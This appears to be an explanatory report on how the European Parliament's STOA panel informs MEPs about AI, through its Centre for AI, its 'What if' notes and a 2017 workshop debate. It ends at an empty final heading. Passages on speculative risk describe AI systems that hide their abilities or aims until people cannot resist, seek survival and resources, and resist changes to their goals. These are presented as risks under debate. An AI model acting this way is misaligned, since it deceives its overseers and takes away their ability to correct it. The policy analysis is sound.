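# How the European Parliament's STOA panel briefs MEPs on AI: workshops, annual lectures and "What if" notes

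## What STOA and its Centre for Artificial Intelligence are

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) is a European Parliament body made up of 27 members of the Parliament (MEPs). It commissions studies on science and technology, publishes short notes for MEPs who have little time to read, and holds public events with outside speakers. STOA was already working on artificial intelligence (AI) before 2019, and in early 2020 it founded a Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) to step up that work.

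STOA informs legislators but has no vote at any stage of lawmaking. In the EU's usual procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament's standing committees examine and amend the proposal, and the Parliament agrees on the final text with the Council, which represents the national governments. STOA's work can affect a law only if MEPs or their staff read a note or attend an event and then use what they learned.

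### The Panel, its chair and its staff

STOA's initials come from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The encyclopedia article *Science and Technology Options Assessment* dates the start of its activity to 1987. STOA contracts experts for particular projects to assess the effects of new technologies, and it still identifies long-term policy options that the Parliament's committees might find useful. The experts come from research institutes, universities, laboratories and consultancies, or work independently.

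According to STOA's *History and mission*, eleven permanent committees nominate the Panel's members: agriculture, culture, employment, the environment, the internal market, international trade, industry and research, legal affairs, civil liberties, regional development and transport. The same text says the Panel exists because legislators need independent, impartial and accessible information about the opportunities, risks and ethical questions that come with science and technology.

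The Panel has two political figureheads, its chair and the Vice-President of the Parliament responsible for STOA. When STOA published its annual report for 2024, in July 2025, Christian Ehler was chair and Victor Negrescu was the responsible Vice-President. Eva Kaili, a Greek Social Democrat, was chair when the Centre began and had become the responsible Vice-President by October 2022.

Parliamentary officials in the Scientific Foresight Unit do the daily work. A European Parliament contact list places the unit in the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department, alongside units that assess the likely impact of laws beforehand and evaluate them afterwards. *AI and Parliaments*, a set of EPRS slides about the service's own role, describes three kinds of work: support for individual members, support for committees in their scrutiny, and the work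 of a think tank whose publications are all in the public domain. Anyone can therefore read what STOA gives to MEPs, but it is much harder to find out which MEPs read it.

### How a subject gets onto the programme

The Panel takes at least some decisions about its AI work collectively at meetings, as it did when it agreed to a partnership with the OECD in September 2020. It also has broad thematic priorities, and ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025) lists three: AI and other disruptive technologies, the European Green Deal, and quality of life. STOA published 13 studies and one briefing under these priorities in 2024. Its subjects that year included textiles, alternative proteins, mental privacy and fishing technology, so the Panel divides its attention between AI and many other topics.

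It is less clear how a priority becomes an event. Neither that summary of the annual report nor the introduction to STOA's web page on AI explains who proposed a given subject, who chose among the proposals or who picked the speakers. Readers also can't see which AI subjects STOA turned down. This limits what they can infer from the list of subjects, since a run of events on one theme may reflect the Panel's judgement of what matters or the interests of one energetic member.

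### What STOA produces

Most of the AI material takes one of these forms:

- An *At a glance note* is the shortest EPRS publication, written for members with little time.
- A *"What if" note* is an At a glance note from STOA that starts from a hypothetical question about a technology and works out the consequences for policy.
- A *STOA study* is a long report for the Panel, usually by outside researchers.
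- A *policy option*, often found at the end of a study, is a possible course of action that STOA sets out without recommending it.
- A *workshop* is a public event in the Parliament, with an MEP in the chair, where invited speakers present and take questions.
- The *annual lecture* is a yearly public event on one theme, given by prominent scientists or other experts.

The first of these is compact. For example, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) covers a whole plenary session of November 2026, has a stated reading time of five minutes, and includes a short statement of its purpose.

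### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

*STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022) described three tasks for the Centre: producing studies, organising public events, and serving as a platform for dialogue and information exchange on AI within the Parliament and beyond. STOA was already doing the first two for science and technology in general. The Centre added a focus on AI and an aim of working with outside institutions. *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* (García Higuera, 2020) said that STOA created the Centre to intensify its AI activities in cooperation with "prestigious organisations at European and global level". Neither account mentions the Centre having its own staff or budget, and both treat it as part of STOA.

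Kaili, as chair, said the Centre would help to build public trust in AI and encourage openness and thought about where the technology was heading. She said more cautiously that it would "aspire to assist" EU policy-makers in their work on AI law. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence* (2024) later went further and credited STOA with contributing to the Parliament's discussions on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

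The Centre is easy to confuse with the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), set up the same year. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* announced that AIDA had 33 members and had elected the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache as chair. Its mandate was to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, from employment and education to defence and e-government. AIDA was a temporary political committee that ran from 2020 to 2022. Its main product was a report, which the full Parliament adopted as a resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. MEPs took positions in the resolution, for instance that the EU had fallen behind China and the United States and should act as a global standard-setter.

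A STOA study or workshop ends without a vote of that kind, and the Parliament as a whole takes no position on it. Two AIDA members also spoke at the meeting that launched the Centre's main outside partnership: Axel Voss, AIDA's rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's report), and Ibán García del Blanco.

### The partnership with the OECD

That partner was the Global Parliamentary Network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy. The network connects members of parliament, who then came from 42 countries. Its members had named digitalisation and AI as a top priority, and at a meeting in October 2019 they asked the OECD for a parliamentary group on AI.

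The STOA Panel agreed to the partnership on 11 September 2020. The partners announced it on 2 December, at an online meeting of the new AI group that STOA co-organised. According to García Higuera, 120 members of parliaments around the world and more than 100 parliamentary staff attended. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, Deputy Secretary-General of the OECD, opened by discussing the use of AI in the Covid-19 pandemic to predict its course and track infected people. He insisted that the technology must stay transparent and its users accountable. Nozha Boujemaa presented the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. Alexandra Geese, a German Green on the STOA Panel, said the lack of health data about women was a source of bias. In a closing session, the parliamentarians compared initiatives in their own legislatures.

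The partnership had two concrete parts: several joint communication projects and a "Legislative Observatory on AI". The communication projects are the better documented. STOA and the OECD produced a first series of podcasts in 2021 and a second in 2022. Lekaviciute lists four episodes for the second series:

| Subject | MEP | Other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | Lina Gálvez Muñoz | Karim Lekadir, head of the cancer-imaging project EUCanImage |
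| Different rules for public and private users under the proposed AI Act | Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques | Ilina Georgieva, of the Dutch research organisation TNO |
| Data governance | Pernille Weiss | Linnet Taylor, professor at Tilburg |
| AI and the risks for democracy | Eva Kaili | Anthony Gooch, of the OECD |

In each of the first three podcast episodes, a member of the STOA Panel appeared with a researcher. The fourth had not yet come out when Lekaviciute wrote in October 2022. The second episode dealt most directly with pending legislation. Its speakers discussed whether the proposed AI Act might allow companies to do things it forbade public authorities to do, such as social scoring, real-time biometric identification and emotion recognition. Leitão-Marques was also Vice-Chair of the internal market committee, so at least one speaker could bring the podcast discussions directly into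 committee work.

It is less clear what became of the observatory. García Higuera's announcement does not explain what it would contain or who would run it, and Lekaviciute's account of the partnership less than two years later does not mention it. The closest trace is in an undated reading list from the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory assembly of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, which includes two C4AI resources, an "AI legislative overview" and an "AI Repository". The list calls AIDA a "former" committee, so it was compiled or updated after AIDA ended. The plan for an observatory may have turned into these two resources, since a legislative overview is roughly what such an observatory would be expected to publish. However, the list does not connect either resource to the OECD or indicate that an observatory ever opened under that name.

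### What became of the Centre

By April 2026 the Centre's name no longer appeared on STOA's web page on AI. *AI-related activities*, as the page is called, gives an overview of studies, events and information, which matches the Centre's old tasks fairly closely. In 2022 the Centre aimed to improve the "quality and coherence" of debate and policy on AI while the EU tried to influence global standards, and STOA now states the page's aim in almost the same words. STOA mentions its work with EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, and EPTA's 2024 report on AI and democracy, but not the OECD partnership.

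The page gives neither a date nor a reason for the new heading. The change does not prove that STOA closed the Centre, since STOA may only have stopped using the label. STOA continued to work on AI, which was still one of its three thematic priorities in 2024.

### The proposal for a new observatory in 2026

Two years after the AI Act entered into force, MEPs returned to the idea of an observatory, this time without the OECD as a partner. The proposal came from the Committee on Constitutional Affairs, which is not among the eleven committees that nominate STOA members. Its rapporteur was Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the centre-right European People's Party. His first text was the European Parliament's *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a draft report of 25 March on the institutional aspects of AI.

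In it Kefalogiannis called for a "European Parliament AI Observatory", a permanent analytical unit inside the Parliament's administration that would serve all committees. The unit would look for gaps and overlaps in EU law on AI, track the effects of AI systems used within the Parliament, and support the monitoring of elections and European political parties. It would have no power to regulate or enforce. Kefalogiannis also wanted it to be invited to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act.

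Under the draft, the observatory should not repeat the work of the Commission's AI Office, but the text does not address duplication inside the Parliament. It does not mention STOA or its Centre, although Kefalogiannis proposed to build the unit on existing expertise and services, at no extra cost. The European Parliament's *Invitation to the Inter-parliamentary Committee Meeting*, which the committee's chair, Sven Simon, sent to national parliaments for a meeting on 14 April 2026, has the same gap. Simon asked whether they saw a need for closer cooperation through such an observatory, and what exchange of information or joint analysis would help them. STOA and the OECD network had offered parliaments something very similar in 2020.

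The committee adopted the report in October, as Cretalive's *Υπερψηφίστηκε η έκθεση Κεφαλογιάννη για τις συνταγματικές πτυχές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026) reported. The full Parliament adopted it on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), published the same day, the observatory remained in the report as a budget-neutral administrative unit. Its tasks included evaluating AI laws once in force and analysing how AI affects democratic processes and the balance between the EU institutions. The article does not mention STOA either.

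Existing services already do some of this work. EPRS has a unit that evaluates laws after they take effect, and the Scientific Foresight Unit has covered AI and its consequences for years. A new unit with no new funding would presumably have to borrow staff from services like these or rename them. The resolution is non-binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) noted, so the vote did not settle the matter.

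The *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) makes a competing proposal for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Addressed to the body in which the Parliament's President and political group leaders organise its business, the letter argues that the EU risks a structural dependence on technology from elsewhere, and that the Parliament needs a focal point for scrutiny and political guidance. A committee would put MEPs in charge of the subject, whereas the observatory would give the existing committees more analysts.

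## The "What if" notes and other short briefings on AI

A "What if" note is about 1,200 to 1,300 words long and takes five or six minutes to read. STOA wrote most of its AI notes before the EU began negotiating the AI Act, and many of them are about what AI could do for people rather than how to regulate it.

### How a note is built

The "What if" notes follow the same structure. The title poses a hypothetical change, and the opening paragraph describes it. In *What if artificial intelligence made work obsolete?*, Philip Boucher (2020) asked what would happen if AI could do a job as well as a person or better, without holidays, sick leave, a union or pay. A short account of the technology follows, then a section titled "Potential impacts and developments". The last section, "Anticipatory policy-making", connects those impacts with EU laws and resolutions and suggests what could come next.

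The notes vary widely in how they divide their space between technology and policy. Boucher defined the technology in one sentence and spent about half the note on policy. In *What if machines made fairer decisions than humans?*, García Higuera (2022) explained at some length how, in machine learning, programmers choose examples from which the system works out its own procedure, instead of writing out each step of a decision. In *What if Europe championed new AI hardware?*, Garcia Higuera and Furman (2024) described several kinds of chip, including photonic chips, which take light directly as an input.

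STOA reuses the text of these notes. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) is dated 8 June, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) published a full version on its blog on 2 July. EPRS says most of its science podcasts also draw on the series. Episodes of the European Parliament's *EPRS Science and Technology podcasts* last roughly three to five minutes. The one on conscious AI lasts 3 minutes 17 seconds, enough for about 500 words at an ordinary speaking pace, so a listener gets less than half of the written argument.

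This reuse can make STOA's output on AI look larger than it is. The Centre's inventory, the *AI Repository* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022), lists the note on work twice, once under publications, with a podcast link, and once under blog posts.

### Which AI subjects the notes cover

The repository, which dates from February 2022, has twelve "What if" notes on AI among its publications. The table adds four later ones.

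| Date | What if… | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | technologies had their own ethical standards? | Machine ethics |
| November 2018 | algorithms could abide by ethical principles? | Machine ethics |
| March 2020 | artificial intelligence made work obsolete? | Work |
| March 2020 | we could fight coronavirus with artificial intelligence? | Covid-19 |
| June 2020 | AI could advance the science surrounding dementia? | Health |
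| November 2020 | AI could help us become "greener"? | Environment |
| December 2020 | AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread of Covid-19? | Covid-19 |
| December 2020 | artificial intelligence in medical imaging could accelerate Covid-19 treatment? | Covid-19 |
| December 2020 | AI could improve thermal imaging, to help fight coronavirus? | Covid-19 |
| December 2020 | blockchain could guarantee ethical AI? | Machine ethics |
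| December 2020 | AI took care of traffic as well as driving? | Transport |
| June 2021 | we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence? | Public debate |
| March 2022 | machines made fairer decisions than humans? | Bias |
| April 2022 | AI regulation promoted innovation? | Regulation |
| October 2023 | generative artificial intelligence became conscious? | Consciousness |
| November 2024 | Europe championed new AI hardware? | Industrial policy |

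Nine of the repository's twelve notes date from 2020, including five from December, and four concern Covid-19. Another title, on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), appears only under audiovisual material and is dated September 2021.

Most of the twelve titles are questions about what AI could do for people if it worked well. Only the title on work mentions a possible loss. None mentions misuse or loss of human control, although individual notes may discuss both.

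The timing is also odd for a series meant to prepare legislators. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. Only four of the notes in the table were published between those dates, compared with nine in 2020. STOA still covered AI during the negotiations, publishing long studies on biometric identification and other subjects.

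The hardware note of November 2024 appears to be the latest on AI. Its podcast came out on 13 December 2024 and was still the newest of 96 episodes in June 2026, according to the feed of the European Parliament's *EPRS Science and Technology podcasts*. The Parliament still publishes short texts on AI elsewhere, such as *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026), which appeared on 2 December 2026 on the site of the European Science-Media Hub, which brings scientists, journalists and policymakers together.

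### The note on work

In his note on the possible end of work, Boucher wrote that AI had started to take on tasks that are repetitive but need long training, such as reviewing legal texts. Lawyers still have to check and use the results, but the same amount of legal work needs less labour, so jobs may disappear. However, lower costs may also raise demand, and people are needed to build and run the systems. Boucher cited two estimates of the share of jobs that automation could take over, 14% and 47%. He added that digitalisation had created 2 million jobs in the EU in ten years, but that there was no guarantee it would create more.

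Because nobody knows how large the effect will be, Boucher considered who would gain and who would lose. In the pessimistic scenario, the owners of the machines grow rich while everyone else loses their role in production and, with it, their bargaining power. In the optimistic scenario, a "Digital Athens", robots do the work that slaves once did and people live at leisure. Both could happen at once if a few countries profit and provide for their citizens while others fall behind. Boucher thought it reckless to assume that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced just because earlier technologies had.

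He then proposed four kinds of measure:

- more computer science in schools, and from an earlier age
- retraining for people who are still in work
- support for new careers, such as advisers who help people manage their privacy settings
- social protection and collective representation for people who work through online platforms.

The argument is weakest in the step from the scenarios to these measures. If workers lose their bargaining power because production no longer needs them, training will not restore it. The first three measures also assume that there will be jobs to train for, which Boucher (2019) had questioned a year earlier in *Why artificial intelligence matters*. He observed that the idea of jobs changing rather than disappearing steers debate towards flexible workforces, and called it no less fanciful than the other futures because it lacked serious evidence. The later note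 nevertheless ends mostly with proposals for a flexible workforce. It proposes nothing on taxes, basic income or the ownership of AI, although its scenarios depend on them.

The note makes few testable predictions, since neither the 14% nor the 47% comes with a date. Its advice on programming has held up least well. Boucher thought pupils would clearly benefit from learning to code, partly for their careers. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the career argument is much less certain. His other reason, that programming helps people understand their digital lives, still holds, as does his advice to teach transferable skills.

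In 2024 the EU adopted a directive on platform workers that went in the direction he suggested, though nothing in the note's history shows that it influenced the directive. Soon after the note, STOA (2021) returned to employment in a full study, *Digital automation and the future of work*, on whether automation would lead to mass unemployment or more productive workers. By then the pandemic had hit millions of low-skilled workers.

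### The note on metaphors

*What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, 2021) is about the language used to debate AI. Its first premise is that a metaphor makes some thoughts easy and others hard. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the literature on AI metaphors, supports this premise. It identifies five stages at which metaphors matter, from innovation to the decisions of legislatures and courts.

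Boucher's next premise is that "intelligence" is a poor word for the technology, partly because people disagree about what human intelligence is. The word also describes how a system's performance looks rather than its technique or use, so it can cover anything from a thermostat to the robot in *The Terminator*. People arguing about "AI" may have different things in mind and disagree less than they think.

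He saw three dangers in describing AI with human words such as "learning", "understanding" and "trust". People may give a system tasks it cannot do. When it fails, they may blame the machine and overlook whoever chose to use it. They may also come to see people and machines as rivals for the same work, when the two could do different parts of it.

The "global AI race" has a similar effect between countries. A race has one finishing line and one winner, so the metaphor leaves little room for cooperation, and the EU seems to be struggling for third place behind the United States and China. The "arms race" metaphor is worse because it makes military spending look necessary. Describing public worries as fear of the Terminator misrepresents the public, because surveys found that Europeans mostly associate robots with production lines and worry about concrete matters such as jobs.

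Boucher concluded that policymakers should name the technique and its use, such as "biometric identification in public spaces". He suggested an "AI Olympics" for international competition, or "moonshots" after the Apollo programme.

These replacements are the weakest part of the note. The Olympics also award bronze medals, and Apollo was part of a race. Boucher also gave no evidence that changing the words would change what governments or companies do. Employers who replace staff with software usually do so because it costs less, as his note on work implies.

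Later events went against him on two points. He praised the draft AI Act for defining AI by specific techniques, such as machine learning, expert systems and statistics. Legislators dropped that list, and the final Act defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which have no single use to name. The idea of a race also persisted. Parliament complained in a 2022 resolution that the EU had fallen behind, and STOA's own 2024 hardware note is about gaining a competitive edge.

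### Fairness, regulation and hardware

In the March 2022 note on fairer decisions, García Higuera suggested that machines may decide more fairly than people because they cannot deliberately hide their biases, provided that someone has properly curated the data. Most of the rest of the note explains why that condition is hard to meet. Some facial recognition systems do badly on black women because the training images included too few of them. Past decisions used as examples may themselves have been unfair. There is also no way to know in advance whether the data cover every aspect of a problem.

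The remedies García Higuera named were SHAP and LIME, methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a particular decision. He wanted the EU to apply existing law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, to new cases before adding more rules. He also favoured regulatory sandboxes, which lift some rules temporarily while a technology and the law governing it develop together. He was more sceptical about certificates, because a system that keeps learning may change after certification.

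However, a bias that is easier to detect is still a bias. Boucher had made nearly the opposite point in 2019, warning that algorithms may look objective because they apply their bias more consistently than people do. An MEP who read both would have had most of an argument about automated decisions, but STOA did not present them as a pair.

A month later, *What if AI regulation promoted innovation?* (Boucher, 2022) rejected the idea that more regulation must mean less innovation. Any innovation redistributes costs and benefits, so it has winners and losers. According to STOA's catalogue entry for the paper (2022), debates should specify which paths of innovation are desirable, for whom, and how policy would help. A legislator can put these questions to a lobbyist who says that a rule will "stifle innovation".

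In a November 2024 note, Garcia Higuera and Furman argued that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, were scarce, used too much energy and were not particularly well suited to machine learning. Companies and universities were already working on replacements, so Europe could enter the market early. The note proposed EU research money, investment in companies with workable designs, and incentives for developers who complied with the AI Act and used European hardware. It also proposed an "EU Safe AI" label to make compliance a selling point.

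The plan depends on customers preferring that label to cheaper or faster chips, and the note gives no evidence that they would. It also discusses risk only briefly. Garcia Higuera and Furman accepted that more efficient chips would spread generative AI further, including deepfakes, but argued that this should not discourage Europe from developing such chips.

### The note on conscious AI

García Higuera (2023), in *What if generative artificial intelligence became conscious?*, wrote during the last months of negotiation on the AI Act. He began with a fear that tools such as ChatGPT might become conscious and behave in unpredictable and therefore unsafe ways, and he asked whether EU law needed another look. His answer goes through these steps:

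1. A neural network consists of simple cells with many connections. Training adjusts the strength of each connection, and the results remain partly unpredictable.
2. Consciousness can arise in a large enough colony of cells, as it does in the human brain.
3. Ants and bees also form colonies with complex behaviour, but these seem to have very little consciousness, perhaps because the insects interact in such limited ways. People have language and form much stronger networks. Human societies still do not seem to be conscious, although the sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the name "collective consciousness" to the beliefs that their members share.
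4. Generative AI learns from the internet, so it reflects the collective consciousness of the society that wrote the material. Collective judgement can be bad, as when a mob does what few of its members would do alone. A conscious AI might likewise pursue something as trivial as "likes".
5. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that sentient machines with a command of language could destroy democracy. People can control a single computer, so the danger would have to come from many connected computers that together became conscious.
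6. Connected computers resemble a society more than a brain, because each can hold its own data and follow its own rules, whereas a neuron cannot. Generative AI should therefore stay far from individual consciousness.
7. Societies still produce mobs, and García Higuera gave the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 as an example. Generative AI could magnify false or biased information in a similar way. The law should therefore deal with data, its governance and liability, and the AI Act would help to show whether the EU needed more.

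The reasoning depends on using "consciousness" in two senses. Durkheim meant shared beliefs, which a language model may well reflect, but the fear at the start is of a machine with its own awareness. Step 6 is even weaker, because a likeness between computers and societies does not establish whether a network of computers could be conscious, especially as García Higuera gave no agreed definition and listed several rival ones, from Freud's to Gramsci's. The step also leaves out the case of a single large model, which is itself a neural network.

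The policy advice still holds, because biased data and unclear liability cause harm whether or not any machine is conscious. García Higuera also treated consciousness only as a danger to people, whereas Boucher, in briefings from 2019, had raised the possibility of artificial suffering and asked whether deleting an emulated brain would be murder.

### Boucher's two briefings of 2019

Those briefings, both from March 2019, are much longer than the notes, at ten and eight pages. In *How artificial intelligence works*, Boucher (2019), who had trained as an AI programmer, explained AI techniques to readers with no technical background. He divided them into two waves and possible future techniques. In the first wave, experts wrote down rules for a computer to follow. In the second, computers found patterns in data for themselves.

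Boucher's main example of the second wave is a neural network that plays backgammon. Numbers for the board and the dice enter at one end, each layer of artificial neurons combines them and passes on the result, and the last layer gives a move. To train such a network, an algorithm measures the error in its output and works backwards through the layers, making changes that reduce the error. Boucher compared this with a hiker who can see only one metre ahead and always takes the steepest way down. The hiker may get stuck in a hole near the top, which is why engineers repeat the training from different starting points. The explanation is still useful, since today's language models are also neural networks that learn by reducing an error step by step. The briefing is out of date on machine writing, which Boucher knew as predictive text, suggested replies and news stories built from set formats.

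In the companion piece, *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher separated present AI from speculative futures. The same term covered both software for the early diagnosis of cancer, which already existed, and self-replicating robots, which he called speculative and unlikely and placed centuries away. People could therefore transfer hopes or fears from one to the other without noticing. Boucher wanted people to specify the method, context, timeframe and probability in every argument about AI. He applied this standard to optimists too, and treated both runaway AI and effortless prosperity through AI as unrealistic, the first a scare story and the second a marketing story.

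He still thought the speculative part was worth reading. Even a very small chance of a grave outcome deserves some reflection, and extreme scenarios can prepare people for milder versions. His scenarios included loss of human autonomy, artificial consciousness, and machines that hide their abilities until they are too powerful for people to control.

As of late 2026, Boucher's four questions are more useful than his division of AI issues into present-day and speculative ones. Self-replicating robots are still speculative, and most of the problems he described as current remain, including bias, opaque decisions, overreliance and the advantage of companies that already hold the data. But he defined artificial general intelligence as AI that performs intelligently across a wide range of contexts, and considered it well beyond the systems of the time. A single model can now write software, prove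 open mathematical conjectures and help design proteins. AI also does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, which brings it closer to what he called the singularity, the point at which AI can produce better AI.

He thought that gradually improving existing methods would probably not be enough for machines to understand and create as people do. Neural networks now do much of the work he thought would need a new paradigm, though whether today's models understand anything is still disputed. A reader who relied on his categories would therefore treat several current questions as matters for the distant future, including how to tell whether a model is concealing what it can do.

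*Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), a full STOA study published a year later, again covered both current and speculative techniques and added a wide range of possible regulatory, technological and social measures.

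## Lectures and workshops on the risks, ethics and regulation of AI

In October 2017, STOA invited five scholars to argue about whether people should fear AI. By January 2020, a member of the European Commission and other speakers were discussing with MEPs how the EU should regulate it. Participants disagreed much more sharply in the first debate, though the second was closer to legislators' daily work.

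### The 2017 workshop and its essays

On 19 October 2017, STOA held a workshop titled "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?" María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP on the STOA Panel, had asked for a debate on whether people could trust AI to benefit society, and she chaired the event.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave the opening lecture. He used long-term measures of human wellbeing to argue that humanity was making progress and had every reason for optimism, according to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017). Four panellists then turned to AI: the computer scientist Peter J. Bentley, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, the statistician Olle Häggström and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

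STOA published essays by the four panellists in March 2018. The European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) describes them as opinion pieces with "diverging perspectives". Boucher (2018), in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, explained that STOA had mixed the disciplines because engineers know more about what is technically possible, social scientists know more about how technology develops in society, and the two groups often struggle to find a common language.

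### Bentley's case against worrying

In the Spanish edition of the collection, Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, set out their positions at length. Bentley dismissed dangerous superintelligence as fiction and gave three "laws" to explain why:

1. *Intelligence grows only in response to challenges.* Software that reads number plates will not become cleverer just because it can rewrite its own code. Someone has to give it harder and more varied problems and reward it for solving them.
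2. *Intelligence needs the right structure.* Extra memory or processors are not enough. Bentley relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no algorithm outperforms all others on every problem, and concluded that each new kind of problem needs a new design.
3. *Intelligence needs exhaustive testing.* A system that sorts objects by 100 features, each with ten possible values, faces 10<sup>100</sup> combinations. Every gain in ability could therefore multiply the testing and slow down progress.

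Bentley also saw no evidence that a superintelligent AI would want to harm anyone. He thought people would shape it to their needs, as they have shaped crops and pets. He was more worried that alarm about the distant future would distract legislators from safety tests for driverless cars, new driving tests for their owners, and rules to stop personalised news from polarising the public.

Häggström replied that a general problem-solver is possible because the human brain is one, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible design. A computer could in principle do the same work or better. He cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2050. Their answers varied so widely that he thought nobody could be certain when it would happen, or whether it would. Bentley had told the workshop that it was "entirely irrational to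 even conceive" that superintelligence would emerge.

The argument continued after the event. In a blog post of March 2018, Häggström criticised Bentley's laws directly, writing that the "no free lunch" theorem matters only in a world without any structure, and that the real world has plenty. He added that no engineer tests every possible case, citing Microsoft Word as an example. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, suggested that an AI might not need every human ability to take control from people. One program, for example, had become superhuman at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner stays there.

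Häggström has proved more accurate than Bentley on this part of the argument. Bentley wrote that no AI could use one method for tasks as different as processing speech, playing a complex video game and planning investments. As of late 2026, a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. The need for testing also hasn't slowed progress as Bentley expected, because companies release models after testing only a small part of what they can do.

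Bentley's practical advice has aged better. He wanted rules for each safety-critical use of AI, which is close to how the AI Act treats high-risk systems. He also wanted regulators to retest any system that keeps learning, an issue García Higuera raised again in his 2022 note on fair decisions.

### What a superintelligent AI would want

Pinker mainly disputed the claim that a superintelligent AI would do anything dangerous. Häggström's argument for it rests on a two-part theory that he named after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine could have a goal that people find stupid, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different final goals would adopt many of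 the same intermediate goals, because these help with nearly everything. Häggström's examples were survival, acquiring hardware and other resources, self-improvement, and hiding their aims until people could no longer resist.

The same list includes keeping the original goal. Suppose the paperclip machine considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems. Because it still has its original goal, it would judge both options by how many paperclips each would produce, and would almost certainly stay with paperclips. Developers would therefore need to give an AI acceptable goals before it became too capable for them to correct, and Häggström thought this could take decades of research.

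Häggström, who was not a neutral witness, quoted Pinker's reply at the workshop as "don't build such stupid systems!" Pinker had assumed that a machine would fight for survival only if someone gave it that goal, although Häggström had explained a few minutes earlier why a machine might adopt it anyway. Pinker restated his position in 2019, writing that nobody would build a machine with the sole aim of making paperclips. That is surely true, but it does not address the wider worry that developers may specify a sensible-sounding goal slightly wrongly.

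Pinker also argued that the public already had nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and might give up on the future if it heard of another threat. Häggström answered that this depends on whether the threat is real, since there is no need to discuss an unreal threat anyway, but silence about a real one could be fatal. They disagreed about autonomous weapons too. Pinker thought that only a madman would build a swarm of robots to attack people by facial recognition, and that modern engineering needs large teams rather than lone geniuses. Häggström pointed to the Manhattan Project, in which a large team built the atomic bomb.

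The Omohundro-Bostrom theory is an argument about what a capable agent with a fixed goal would do, and Häggström admitted that it lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem. It gives a reason to take the danger seriously but no way to estimate how likely it is.

### Brundage's hopes and Metzinger's demands

Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called himself a conditional optimist. He described what people might gain if they learned to control AI, avoided a reckless race to develop it and prevented a few from taking all the power and wealth. AI could speed up science and other work, and let people live well without having to take jobs they did not want.

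Brundage's most original suggestion was that AI could help states cooperate. States often break agreements because nobody can check on them, and AI could monitor compliance with arms treaties by analysing far more data than human inspectors can. To limit abuse, software might analyse encrypted data without any person seeing the contents. Brundage acknowledged that governments have misused surveillance, but encryption alone would not prevent this, because a government that controls such a system could also change it. His essay also assumes away the main dangers at the start, so it explains why advanced AI is worth wanting without showing that it is likely to go well.

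Metzinger made fifteen recommendations to legislators, starting with an EU charter on AI that would lead to a global one. He feared that without worldwide rules, companies would move research to countries with lax safety standards, much as they move profits to avoid tax. He wanted the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons on its territory and to study an unconditional basic income. Because existing institutions reacted too slowly, he also asked the EU to fund research on faster forms of governance. One possibility he described was Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach's proposal for committees that would coordinate regulators' work and warn them early.

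Metzinger's most unusual demand was a ban on research that aimed at, or risked creating, conscious machines. Such machines might suffer, and developers could copy them in huge numbers, while no law or ethics committee represented their interests. A ban in the EU alone could cause the relocation he feared, so this proposal depends heavily on the global charter. Yet he considered international cooperation very unlikely given the incentives at the time.

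Häggström later came to see this sort of pessimism as a danger. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, Häggström (2024) distinguished doubts about solving technical alignment from doubts that countries and companies could agree to hold back. Researchers would probably keep working on alignment even if the prospects looked poor. But a government that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back itself, so pessimism about cooperation can make it fail.

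### What MEPs took from the debate

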